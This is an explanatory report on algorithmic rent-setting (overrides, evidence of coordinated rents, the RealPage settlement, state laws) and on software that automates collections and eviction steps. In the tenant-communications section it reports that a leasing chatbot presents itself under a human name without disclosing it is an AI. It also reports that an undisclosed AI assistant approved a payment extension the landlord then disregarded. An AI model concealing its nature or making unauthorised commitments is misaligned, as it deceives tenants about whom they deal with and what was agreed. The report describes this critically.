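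Owners also differ in how much they mind losing tenants. Camden's turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 after it introduced YieldStar, while its revenue grew by 7.4%, according to ProPublica. Tami Drougas, who oversees a 74-unit building in Seattle without rent-setting software, prefers small increases because they keep turnover and her expenses low. Overriding the software to keep a good tenant at a lower rent could therefore be sensible in a building like hers but a mistake at Camden.

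Overrides probably matter more for renewals than for empty apartments. A landlord who asks too much for an empty apartment loses some days of rent and can then lower the price, but a tenant who gets too high a renewal offer may leave before the landlord can correct it. ProPublica describes how Kaylee Hutchinson, a Boston renter whose landlord used RealPage, learned days into the first pandemic lockdowns that her rent was going up. When she protested that people were fleeing the city, staff insisted that the market rate was 6.5% above what she was paying. The article doesn't establish that the software produced that figure. A few weeks later she saw a vacant apartment in her building advertised for less, and she and her fiancé moved to another of the landlord's units, so the landlord kept them as tenants but had to fill their old apartment.

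## Does a landlord's power to reject a price prevent coordinated rents?

A manager who reviews a recommended rent checks whether it suits her building. She has no reason to reject a rent that earns the building more, even if it earns more only because rival buildings are raising their rents too. Her power to reject recommendations can therefore protect the owner from bad prices and still leave renters paying coordinated rents.

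### Two buildings on one street

Two hypothetical 100-unit buildings each charge $2,000 a month, fill 97 units and collect $194,000. If only one raises its rent to $2,100, it fills 90 units and collects $189,000. If two of the seven tenants it loses move to the other building, that building fills 99 units and collects $198,000. If both charge $2,100, tenants can't save money by switching between them, so each building fills 95 units and collects $199,500.

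| Monthly income of one building | The other charges $2,000 | The other charges $2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| It charges $2,000 | $194,000 | $198,000 |
| It charges $2,100 | $189,000 | $199,500 |

A manager who doesn't know what the other building will do should probably reject a recommendation to charge $2,100. Accepting earns her building $5,000 a month less than rejecting if the other building stays at $2,000, and only $1,500 more if the other building also raises its rent to $2,100. Accepting pays on average only if she is at least 77% sure that the other building will raise its rent. If she is that sure, she should accept, and a more careful review would only confirm her decision. If both managers accept, the two buildings together collect $11,000 more a month than if both had stayed at $2,000. The remaining 190 tenants each pay $100 more a month, and four more apartments are empty.

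The managers never have to speak to each other. If both buildings use the same software, each manager has some reason to expect that the other is getting a similar recommendation. Nonpublic competitor data can make them more confident of this, for example by showing that the other building is nearly full and has just offered renewals at $2,100.

More information can do harm in pricing, unlike in tenant screening, where the full court record can help a reviewer spot a mistake. A manager who sees a rival's private plans can safely make a rent increase that competition would have made risky. She can still have full information about her own building, including its forecast and the rules behind the recommendation, without seeing any of the rival's data.

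A low acceptance rate does not rule out coordination either. If both managers accept only half the increase and charge $2,050, each has overridden the software, but their rents have still gone up together.

Rents can also rise together without coordination. If a large employer opens near two buildings, demand rises at both, and their managers might each charge more even if neither has ever used the software. Evidence of coordination therefore has to distinguish it from ordinary responses to the market.

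### Better pricing or coordination?

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), is the most detailed attempt to do this. They used annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas, with 37,216 buildings in the data by 2019. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

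Calder-Wang and Kim first compared buildings that used the software with non-users in the same area and quality range. Buildings with the software charged less and were fuller during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged more and were emptier during the recovery of 2014 to 2016. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software helped managers respond to the market, because coordinating landlords would have kept rents up.

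The higher rents in the recovery could reflect either better pricing or coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighborhoods within the same area. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Unusually strong demand would have raised both rents and occupancy, so it doesn't easily explain this pattern, but higher costs might.

To deal with costs, they built a model of renters' choices in ten cities from 2009 to 2019. In this model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its demand. If all the buildings in the data raise theirs by 1%, they lose only about 1.3%, because tenants have fewer places to go. (Renters in the two-building example are less sensitive to price than this, so it makes a joint increase look easier than it may be.)

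The model shows how far above cost a landlord would set the rent if it considered only its own profit, and how far if it also considered the profits of other landlords using the same software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs. Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to the number of similar buildings competing nearby. Calder-Wang and Kim tested which assumption came closer to meeting this condition.

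For 2009 to 2017, the data favored joint profit-making among users of RealPage's YieldStar and, separately, among users of a rival product, LRO. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, where anything above 1.96 counts as significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups, which makes the findings within each group more convincing, since a general flaw in the model might have produced apparent coordination between them too. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, and for 2018 and 2019 the test couldn't distinguish full coordination among all the merged company's users from competition.

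Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. Across about 4.2 million apartments, that is roughly $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though they give the yearly total as about $1.5 billion. Both yearly figures may be too low because they leave out landlords without the software who raised rents in response.

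The data end before RealPage introduced AI Revenue Management in 2020, so the study tests its predecessor. They also record each building's manager only as of 2019, so the study may count some buildings as using the software in years when another company ran them without it. More importantly, the researchers never saw the algorithms, so they can say that rents looked coordinated, but not how this happened or whether anyone broke the law.

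### Coordinated rents without a plan

One possibility they raise is that pricing software could wrongly estimate how renters respond to rent increases. Suppose both buildings in the example raise rents to $2,100 in the same month and each ends up with 95 tenants instead of 97. Software that uses data only from its own building would estimate that a 5% increase drives away about 2% of tenants. If only that building had raised its rent, it would have lost 7%. The software would underestimate how much competition restrains the rent and might recommend another increase.

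*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) tests a flawed pricing method of this general kind in a simulation of the Boston rental market. The simulation treats 801 typical rentals as independent firms, and their rents still end up above the competitive level. If this happens in real markets, a manager would have little chance of noticing, because her building's records would support the recommendation and nobody would have shared confidential information or agreed to anything.

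### The White House estimate and the industry's replies

The White House Council of Economic Advisers gives a higher and better-known estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It puts the cost of coordination at an average of $70 a month per affected apartment, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, and considers this a likely lower bound.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' estimate isn't independent confirmation, because it takes its measures of renters' price sensitivity from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study (*Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*, 2024). In that version, a building that raised its rent by 1% alone lost 4.79% of its demand, but if all buildings raised rents by 1% together, they lost 1.93%. The Council assumed that the loss falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as more apartments use the software,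 so a building would lose about 4.1% if a quarter of apartments used it. The Council also assumes that users coordinate and estimates the cost, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim test whether they coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim's lower and more recent estimate is the better guide, though it describes 2019.

RealPage says its data have historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the landlords' association AAMD, argues that the software spares managers some trial and error in finding the right rent. The recession results give both claims some support, but software that lowers rents in a recession can still help landlords overcharge when the market is strong.

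Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, challenge the idea that sharing data harms renters at all. They model landlords with a fixed number of apartments in three cases: each landlord knows only their own occupancy, each knows everyone's, or all set prices to maximize their joint profit. In the model, sharing occupancy data strengthens competition because landlords respond to their rivals' actual vacancies that day rather than to an average. For example, a manager who learns that the building across the street has 20 empty units might well cut her rent before the manager there does.

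They also find that landlords gain less from coordinating when buildings are nearly full. A full building has no room for a rival's tenants, so the two landlords would hardly compete even without coordinating. PYMNTS uses this result to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small.

Nonpublic competitor data may lower rents if landlords keep competing, but can also make it safer for them to stop competing. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a model to separate the two effects.

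### An experiment with overrides

Laboratory evidence on human control is more encouraging. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in Germany play sellers in a market. In each round, two sellers each chose a price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers willing to pay up to 4 bought from the cheaper seller. If the prices were equal, the sellers split the customers.

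The researchers had trained an algorithm that charges 4 as long as both sellers do. If the other seller undercuts it, the algorithm drops its price to 1 in the next round and returns to 4 after both have charged 1. A third of the participants had no algorithm. Another third could let it set their prices for an entire game. The rest could have it fill in a recommended price, which they could change in every round.

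Two sellers who both let the algorithm set their prices charged 4, the most profitable price. When both received recommendations they could override, the average price was only about 2.5. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm and undercut each other. By the last of the five games, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it.

However, apartment managers have much less reason to undercut each other than the sellers in the experiment did. A seller who charged 3 when a rival charged 4 won all 60 customers and earned 180 in that round instead of 120. In the two-building example, a manager who goes back to $2,000 while the other building stays at $2,100 fills four more apartments but earns $1,500 less a month. Even if she filled all 100 apartments, she would earn only $500 more.

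Overriding a recommendation also took no extra effort in the experiment, whereas RealPage's clients had to give reasons. The White House Council of Economic Advisers argues that rents can stay above the competitive level when overriding is burdensome. Normann and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which pricing algorithms raised prices in markets with human participants, but the researchers in those experiments decided who used an algorithm. The power to override can break up coordination, but probably only if undercutting is profitable and takes the manager little effort.

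### What the federal settlement changes

The Department of Justice filed a settlement with RealPage on November 24, 2025 that covers both the manager's freedom to choose a price and the data used to recommend one.

When the software recommends a rent, it may now use only the landlord's own data and public information, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a new building lacks two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area.

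The rules for training the models are looser. RealPage may train them on other landlords' nonpublic data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in effect. It generally must not train them on rents, except for the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models trained on nonpublic data must not distinguish between places within the country. RealPage also has to stop surveying landlords for competitors' data, and its pricing advisors must not pass on such data.

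Several other terms change the software's features:

| Term | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage may not prevent or impede overrides | The manager's choice | Her employer may still discourage them |
| RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations or reward them for it | The landlord's choice | A landlord may still reward its own staff for accepting |
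| Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept settings | The landlord's choice | Changes within those settings still take effect without review |
| Limits on increases and cuts must be symmetric, and the landlord must set them | A tilt toward higher rents | In a strong market, every building may still get increases |
| RealPage may not artificially lower the number of leases a building aims for | A tilt toward higher rents | The landlord may still choose a low occupancy target |
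| No nonpublic competitor data in live recommendations | What the software uses | Advertised rents remain available to everyone |

Symmetric limits correct the old, rigid price floor. If the range is $1,900 to $2,300 and the landlord allows rents up to 5% above the ceiling, the software must also allow them up to 5% below the floor, or $1,805. A manager whose software calculates $1,850 will now see that figure instead of $1,900.

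These changes should make her review more meaningful, but they don't change why she would accept $2,100 in the two-building example. If she expects the other building to charge that much, accepting is still the profitable choice, however easy it is to say no. The data limits help more because they leave her less certain of what the other building will do, though she can still look up its advertised rent. With daily pricing, a landlord could also try $2,100 for a few days and return to the old rent if the other building doesn't follow, which might cost very little.

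The settlement's success will also depend on enforcement. A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for three years. The government can extend that period by up to 18 months and may inspect the software's code. Someone will have to decide whether asking for a written reason, as RealPage used to, would "impede" overrides or merely document them.

Some critics wanted a tougher deal, but in May 2026 the government told the court that the settlement fully resolves the problem, despite criticism from a pro-enforcement group (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A lawyer for RealPage says the decree confirms that the company's past and planned product changes are legal. Lawyers at the firm Fenwick caution that the decree offers other companies no absolute safe harbor (Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*).

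The settlement between RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice is final. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that the judge had signed off on it. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* says the judge approved the final judgment and that it covers only the federal government and RealPage. A later Justice Department filing about the landlord Willow Bridge also describes the judgment as entered. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), published the day before Dixon's report, has a summary that contradicts its headline by calling the approval preliminary. The summary also includes the states in the deal. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

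### The states and the renters

RealPage argues that its deal with the Justice Department leaves the states with nothing to sue over. The states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Several landlords have settled separately. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, to stop using software that draws on competitors' sensitive data, and to accept a monitor if it uses other pricing software, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In June 2026, a judge approved LivCor's settlement with nine states, also for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Washington, DC, which brought its own case, has agreed to $9.3 million in settlements with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage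 Case*.

Renters also brought a class action in Tennessee. Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, reported on October 16 that a judge had given final approval to about $360 million in settlements with dozens of landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate nationwide overcharges of $105 million a month, so the settlements equal about three and a half months of overcharges, although not every user of the software was part of these deals.

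The renters' settlements also prevent the attorneys general of Washington, DC, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State from seeking damages for residents, though they may still seek fines and court orders, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert who says the outcome is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

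### Is the freedom to reject a legal defense?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, which means the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it harmed the market. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harms against benefits. Landlords argue that they haven't fixed prices if each of them can reject the recommended rent.

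That argument did not get the renters' case against RealPage dismissed. In December 2023 the Tennessee court let the main claims proceed under the rule of reason. According to Mondaq, the court found a plausible risk of harm when firms that control much of the market exchange sensitive data on prices and supply. A landlord can take part in such an exchange and still reject many of the resulting recommendations.

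A year later, a federal judge in Seattle went further in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (2024), a case about competing rent-setting software, and ruled that the renters had adequately alleged a per se violation. Federal antitrust agencies had argued in the case that competitors who agree on a starting price have fixed prices even if they later depart from it. In *Information Sharing, Pricing Algorithms, and Antitrust Liability*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected a per se ruling on pricing algorithms to strengthen enforcement.

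In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of hotel guests' lawsuit over pricing software used on the Las Vegas Strip. Each hotel had licensed the software but remained free to set its own prices, and the guests didn't claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. By the time of the appeal, they had also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other.

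The freedom to reject recommendations thus seems to help defendants most when nobody has pooled confidential data and nothing else points to an agreement. It helps much less when the plaintiffs object to the exchange of data itself. In its case against Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice argues that adopting RealPage's software probably aligns how landlords set prices, and that landlords understand this. On that theory, the agreement comes before the manager reviews a rent. But all three court rulings came before trial and tested only the plaintiffs' allegations, so they leave open how much an actual history of overrides would count.

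### Laws on rent-setting software

McQuade (2025), in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that existing antitrust law doesn't adequately cover RealPage's methods and that legislatures should target the critical features of those methods. Mondaq's summary compares laws passed by three states, which differ in how much the landlord's freedom to choose matters.

New York's law, in effect since December 15, 2025, restricts rent decisions "based on recommendations" from software that collects and analyzes data from two or more landlords, whether the data is public or private. It also covers decisions about lease renewals and occupancy. A manager who carefully reviews a recommendation and then accepts it has still based her decision on it, so her review may be no defense. Individuals face up to four years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and companies face a fine of up to $1 million.

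California amended its antitrust law in October 2025 to prohibit using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and, separately, coercing anyone to adopt a recommended price. A manager's freedom to refuse a price matters more under this law, because a vendor that pressures landlords to accept could break it even without a wider conspiracy. The law also covers algorithms that use public data, but some lawyers argue that using one is legal unless there is also a conspiracy or coercion.

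Connecticut's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and prohibits setting rents or occupancy levels with software that uses nonpublic competitor data, even if the data are anonymous. It comes closest to the federal settlement's limits on live recommendations, but it applies to any vendor.

In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses nonpublic competitor data, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis passed similar bans. RealPage sued both Berkeley, California, and New York State in 2025, arguing that their laws violate its freedom of speech. Its argument depends on treating a recommended rent as advice that a landlord is free to ignore.

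## Who decides when software recommends a late notice, a non-renewal or an eviction?

Software can send a late notice without anyone approving it, but a person usually decides whether to take the tenant to court or end the lease. Those decisions are harder to reverse than a late notice.

### From a missed payment to a judgment

When rent is unpaid, enforcement starts from the ledger, the landlord's running account of a tenant's charges and payments. Several vendors sell software that reads the ledger and acts on it. Bisnow's *AI Is Coming For Delinquent Renters* describes EliseAI's collections product, which covered 1,073,000 apartments about a year after launch. SurfaceAI's *Delinquency management, on autopilot* advertises an AI agent, still in beta, that handles late rent from the first notice to the final follow-up. EvictSync, a smaller vendor, extends the automation to court papers in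 *Eviction Workflow Automation*. Yardi (2026) has announced AI agents for "every multifamily role and workflow".

The table shows what such tools can do at each step. It relies on vendors' descriptions of their own products, and a landlord may use only some of the features.

| Step | What the software can do | Who approves it | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Call, text or email the tenant and answer questions | Usually nobody, once the landlord has set the schedule | Easy, unless someone else has heard about the debt |
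| Late fee | Add the fee after a deadline | Nobody, if automatic fees are on | Easy, if someone notices before it leads to more fees |
| Formal notice | Draft it, or send it on a set day | A manager, or nobody if a rule sends it | The landlord can withdraw it, but the tenant may already have moved out |
| Payment plan | Arrange installments and track them | Depends on the landlord's settings | Hard for a tenant who has relied on it |
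| Court filing | Prompt the manager and assemble the papers | A manager, often with a lawyer | The landlord can drop the case, but the record may remain |
| Judgment | Nothing, since a judge decides | A judge | Takes an appeal, or a landlord who agrees not to enforce it |

A landlord who uses EliseAI's product chooses how often it contacts late payers, and its tone becomes more pointed with people who have paid late before. EliseAI's *AI Automation for Delinquency Management* offers to automate 90% of payment communications, so staff would rarely see an individual message before it goes out. A mistaken reminder does little harm if the tenant can point out the error. It may do more harm if the software has also contacted a guarantor, someone who promised to pay if the tenant doesn't. EliseAI's *AI for Centralized Property Management* lists contacting guarantors among the product's functions.

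A late fee charged by mistake can lead to more fees. In a hypothetical case, a tenant pays her $1,400 rent on time, but the office enters the payment late and the software adds a $75 fee. The next month she pays $1,400 on time. If the software puts $75 of it toward the old fee, her rent is $75 short, and it adds another fee. By the sixth month she owes $450, even though she paid her full rent on time every month. Some leases and local laws prohibit applying payments to fees before rent, but the software applies them in whatever order someone has set.

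In most places, a landlord must serve a formal notice before going to court. The notice typically gives the tenant a set number of days to pay or move out. In a workflow that SurfaceAI describes, fixed rules trigger a reminder on day 3, a formal notice on day 5 and a referral to management on day 10. The tenant would therefore get the formal notice five days before the software referred the case to a manager.

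SurfaceAI argues that without such rules, one manager sends notices on day 3 and another waits until day 7. Treating tenants alike is a benefit, provided the software counts from the right day. Many leases make rent due on the first but not late until the fifth. A legal aid lawyer warns in WJXT's *Evicted despite paying rent* (2025) that a Florida tenant who relies on such a grace period and pays on the fourth may already be in default.

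EliseAI's software can alert a manager when a tenant has been behind on payments for a chosen number of days. A company executive showed Bisnow a short example. It listed a balance of $923.47, outstanding for 15 days, followed by the question "Have you initiated the eviction process?" and buttons for yes and no. As Bisnow describes it, the alert didn't include the reason for the debt. A manager could easily mistake it for a routine reminder, although it is closer to a recommendation to sue.

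EliseAI can also draft an eviction notice for the landlord to put on the tenant's door, but it doesn't file evictions, "at least for now", the executive, Jacob Kosior, said. EvictSync's software does more of the preparation. It checks tenants' balances every morning, sends notices when a balance crosses a threshold and assembles the court papers. The landlord chooses how much to automate and approves "the calls that matter". EvictSync claims that communication between managers and lawyers adds 4 to 8 days to each case and promises to cut this delay. But some of those days may be useful, because a late payment or a missing check could still turn up.

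### What tenants tell a chatbot

Before joining EliseAI, Kosior worked for a property manager. He told Bisnow that tenants "calling in with sob stories" used to bias staff, and that AI removes this bias entirely. Eric Dunn, director of litigation at the National Housing Law Project, a tenants' rights organization, partly agrees. He said that human managers can be hostile or play favorites, and that a machine presumably won't.

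A tenant's explanation may include something the landlord needs to know. A tenant who says he has been in hospital might also be asking for more time because of a disability, or mentioning that a charity will pay next week. If the software treats this as just an excuse, the manager who later decides whether to file for eviction may never hear of it, though the tenant may assume she has. EliseAI's software introduces itself with a human name and says it is a virtual assistant only if the tenant asks, which Dunn considers deceptive.

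Laura Mack owed $3,934.17 at Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina, and on October 23, 2026, a court ruled for the landlord. On November 8 she received an email asking when she could pay. She proposed November 30, and the apartment's AI assistant replied that this "works". An eviction notice followed on November 16, and she lost her home soon afterwards, according to Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home after apartment's AI assistant approves rent*.

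Mack says the leasing office told her that an AI assistant called Olivia had written both emails and granted the extension by mistake. Landymore (2026) adds in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* that the complex had told residents about an AI agent in December 2025, but these emails carried no AI label. The AI also expressed sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling, which helped convince her she was writing to a person.

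The landlord's spokesman says the emails concerned only the debt, which Mack owed whether or not she kept the apartment, and didn't change the court's order. He also says the office told her on November 18 that a payment arrangement wouldn't stop the lockout. Mack replies that she had paid after earlier judgments and stayed in the apartment. UKNIP's *Tenant says AI chatbot approved late rent before eviction* reports that the complex has not publicly accepted her account and that the legal effect of the emails is unresolved.

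Even if the landlord is right about the law, anyone who knew about the judgment should have seen that the reply was misleading. Landlords can turn off EliseAI's product for a tenant who is heading for eviction. A similar switch might have prevented the exchange in Raleigh, but someone would have had to remember to use it.

### Why the filing matters most

An eviction filing opens a court case, and in many places the record stays public even if the landlord drops the case a week later. Screening companies can then pass the record on to other landlords.

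An eviction filing can keep tenants from renting elsewhere even if the landlord dismisses the case, though landlords who file early tend to play this down. American Landmark, which owns about 34,000 apartments in the American South, usually files once rent is 10 to 15 days late. Its chief executive, Joseph Lubeck, says in Type Investigations' *The Eviction Kings* (2025) that the company dismisses the vast majority of cases because tenants pay before the court date, and that a filing alone doesn't affect their credit reports. But landlords check court records too. Justin Tucker of Legal Aid of North Carolina says some in the state refuse anyone with a filing, and tenants there have no way to remove one. A tenant in South Carolina said that during American Landmark's latest case against her and her husband, they were rejected for every apartment they applied for in a neighboring town.

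Some landlords file against the same tenants repeatedly. At one complex in Charlotte, North Carolina, American Landmark filed 244 eviction cases in 2024 for 357 apartments, or 68 per 100. The previous owner filed 16 per 100 in 2019. Princeton University's Eviction Lab found an average of about 7 per 100 across the cities and states it tracked in 2024. Lubeck told Type Investigations that such figures couldn't be accurate, but later said there might be 50 filings at a 200-unit property, or 25 per 100.

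Tenants filed a class action against the company in October 2026. Their lawyers analyzed thousands of court records and found that more than 40% of the tenants American Landmark files against in North Carolina face another filing later, according to The Nation. The company denies the suit's claims.

Landlords can benefit from filing repeatedly, because a court date puts pressure on the tenant and landlords can pass on some of their costs. Those fees make the next month's rent harder to pay. One Charlotte tenant said American Landmark charged him about $300 for each of four cases. The suit alleges that the company charged its lead plaintiff, Diron Kelly, about $1,000 in legal fees on a balance of less than $2,000. North Carolina lets landlords charge court costs plus lawyers' fees of up to 15% of the overdue balance, and in Kelly's case that 15% would be less than $300. The suit also alleges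 that the company twice demanded legal fees for evictions it had never filed.

Landlords can do all of this without AI. Before they had today's collection tools, Mother Jones' *Jared Kushner's Real Estate Company Just Got Sued* (2017) reported that tenants in Maryland had accused a company owned by Kushner of "fee-churning" that led to endless debt and evictions. But filing for eviction takes staff time, and software that assembles the papers reduces it.

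### Do these tools lead to more evictions or fewer?

Cheaper filing could lead landlords to file more cases, but earlier reminders could reduce the number by getting more tenants to pay before day 15. The figures landlords and vendors publish cover collections and don't show which effect is larger.

The best-known figure comes from the landlord Brookfield. One of its executives told Bisnow that one building's collection rate rose from 97.6% to 99.6% during a pilot of EliseAI's product, and that the building reached this level 14 days faster on average. On $200,000 of monthly rent, that would cut unpaid rent from $4,800 to $800. But this was a single building, and Bisnow mentions no similar building without the software for comparison. If Brookfield chose a building where collections had been unusually poor, the rate might have recovered somewhat anyway.

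Other figures have similar weaknesses. Kosior gives a gain of 1.5% to 2% for his former employer, Cardinal Group, and EliseAI advertises a gain of 1.8% in three months at properties where the landlord Greystar adopted the product. *Rent Collections the Next Step in Multifamily AI Adaptation* (2023) reports an average improvement of 40% in "baseline collections" at about 3,000 apartments that used software from another vendor, Colleen. A landlord that already collects most of its rent can't collect 40% more, so this figure presumably covers only late rent.

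A building's collection rate can rise because tenants pay sooner or because the landlord has evicted those who didn't pay. None of these figures comes with the number of eviction filings before and after the software was adopted, so they don't show how AI affects evictions. Measuring that effect would require comparing filings at similar buildings with and without the software.

### Two tenants in forty

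Suppose software recommends 40 eviction filings in a month and 5% of them are based on ledger errors. If the manager approves the whole list, she will file to evict two tenants who owe nothing.

Spot checks would probably miss both errors. If she opens four of the 40 ledgers at random, she has about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two wrong ones. Checking all 40 for 20 minutes each would take more than 13 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $400, or $200 for each wrongful filing she prevents. If a filing she later has to drop costs the landlord $150, the landlord loses money on the checks unless a wronged tenant sues. A clean record could be worth far more than $200 to each of the two tenants, but the landlord doesn't receive that benefit.

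A dispute in Raleigh suggests one way software could wrongly recommend an eviction. A landlord there decided to evict a woman and her three children over a missed payment of $1,900, although she says she had delivered a check to his home, according to WRAL's *Rats, mold and electrical hazards*. If nobody entered a check like that, software would treat the payment as missed.

A ledger can also show the right amount owed but attribute it to the wrong person. A renter near Raleigh paid her share every month and then learned that the housing authority hadn't paid its part for over a year, as ABC11's *Woman says housing authority failed to pay thousands owed in rent* (2026) reports. Federal rules don't allow a landlord to evict a voucher holder during the lease because the agency failed to pay its share. Software that uses only the total balance would still treat her as a late payer. In a similar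 case, the authority covered three missed payments but not the landlord's late fees, according to ABC11's *Housing Authority fails to pay tenant's rent for 3 months*.

Other balances include charges the tenant disputes. The Real Deal's *Billing email adds twist to Brookfield tenant suit* (2025) describes a class action accusing Brookfield of overbilling for utilities and fees at an 843-unit complex in Washington, DC. Nobody has linked those charges to AI. But software that collects whatever is on the ledger will pursue a disputed fee along with the rent, and a tenant who pays only the undisputed part will appear to be behind.

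Some wrongful filings may have nothing to do with rent. The owners of River Park Towers, a subsidized complex of 1,654 apartments in the Bronx, have filed more than 460 eviction cases since July 2024 over annual income paperwork. The Legal Aid Society, which represents the tenants, alleges in *LAS Sues to End Mass Eviction Campaign at Housing Complex* that tenants repeatedly handed in the forms but management failed to process them.

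If these claims are true, a lawyer could have read every case file before signing and still missed the problem, because the files came from faulty records. Software that assembles court papers from a ledger creates the same risk. The lawyer trusts the manager, the manager trusts the ledger, and nobody checks whether the tenant owes the money. A better check compares the ledger with something outside it, such as a bank record or the tenant's receipt. Lawsuits can't show how often managers and lawyers sign without checking, because people sue only when they have found a possible error.

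Dunn also asks whether a software company that drafts legal documents for landlords is practicing law. A lawyer who signs a filing has professional duties to the court that a vendor supplying the draft may not have.

### What a balance leaves out

Even a correct balance isn't enough to decide whether to file. The reviewer also has to see:

- **Pending rental assistance**, with the amount and the expected date. If $1,500 is due next week toward a debt of $1,600, going to court may cost more than waiting.
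- **Repair disputes**, including any rent the tenant has withheld and the reason she gave.
- **Disability requests**, such as asking to pay on the tenth because disability benefits arrive on the ninth. The landlord may have a legal duty to consider this.
- **Partial payments and payment plans**, including promises made by a chatbot. In some US states, a landlord who accepts part of the rent after serving a notice may have to start again.

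Repair disputes are especially easy to mistake for ordinary debts. Tenants at Astoria Tower in Chicago formed an association and together reduced their rent payments under a city ordinance that covers landlords' failure to make repairs. Miner, Barnhill & Galland (2026), the law firm representing them, alleges that the landlord responded with five-day eviction notices to dozens of them. The city had already brought its own case over conditions in the building. No source suggests that software recommended these notices, but a rule based on unpaid balances would have flagged the same tenants. A person who noticed that dozens of neighbors had underpaid at the same time would have good reason to ask why.

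### Ending a lease without a reason

A landlord who doesn't want to prove a debt can often wait for the lease to end. The City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures* lists the end of the term as a ground for removal, separate from unpaid rent and broken lease conditions. Some places require more, such as England, where private landlords need a legal ground to end a tenancy under the Renters' Rights Act 2025.

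Where landlords don't have to give a reason for not renewing a lease, a mistaken recommendation not to renew is harder to correct than a mistaken recommendation to file for eviction. A tenant sued for $900 can produce a receipt, but one who is told only that her lease is ending has nothing to rebut, even if the software confused her with a neighbor. Only the manager could catch that mistake, and she may not have to write down why she accepted the recommendation.

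Vendors mostly advertise software for keeping tenants. A sponsored article, The Real Deal's *Introducing EliseAI*, describes a product that sends renewal reminders and makes tenants more likely to stay. The renewal-prediction models in rent-setting software estimate whether a tenant will renew, not whether the landlord should keep her. But the same records could support a recommendation against renewal. Suppose a landlord has software rank 20 expiring leases by expected profit. A tenant who reported a leak, a broken heater and mold costs more than a neighbor who reported nothing, so she ranks near the bottom. Many US states forbid landlords to punish tenants for requesting repairs, but a manager who sees only the ranking could decline to renew her lease without knowing that her repair requests lowered her rank.

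A landlord can also end tenancies by raising the rent, and a manager who approves the increase does not have to decide which tenants should leave. Lubeck told Type Investigations that American Landmark typically raises rents by $100 to $400 a month after taking over a property, and that its "modeling" predicts 45% of the existing tenants will leave.

### Cameras and door logs

Cameras and electronic door logs can give a landlord other grounds for eviction. Raleigh's handbook gives extra occupants as an example of a lease violation, and an entry log looks like an easy way to find them.

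Suppose a lease limits guests to 14 nights a month, and software reports that the same visitor entered an apartment on 20 evenings and recommends a notice for an unauthorized occupant. The log records 20 arrivals, but the visitor may never have stayed overnight. He could be a father who puts his children to bed and leaves through a door without a sensor, or a carer whom a disabled tenant has a right to have there despite the lease's limit. The reviewer needs the exit times, the footage and the tenant's explanation to tell these cases apart. If the software identified the visitor by his face, she should compare the images herself.

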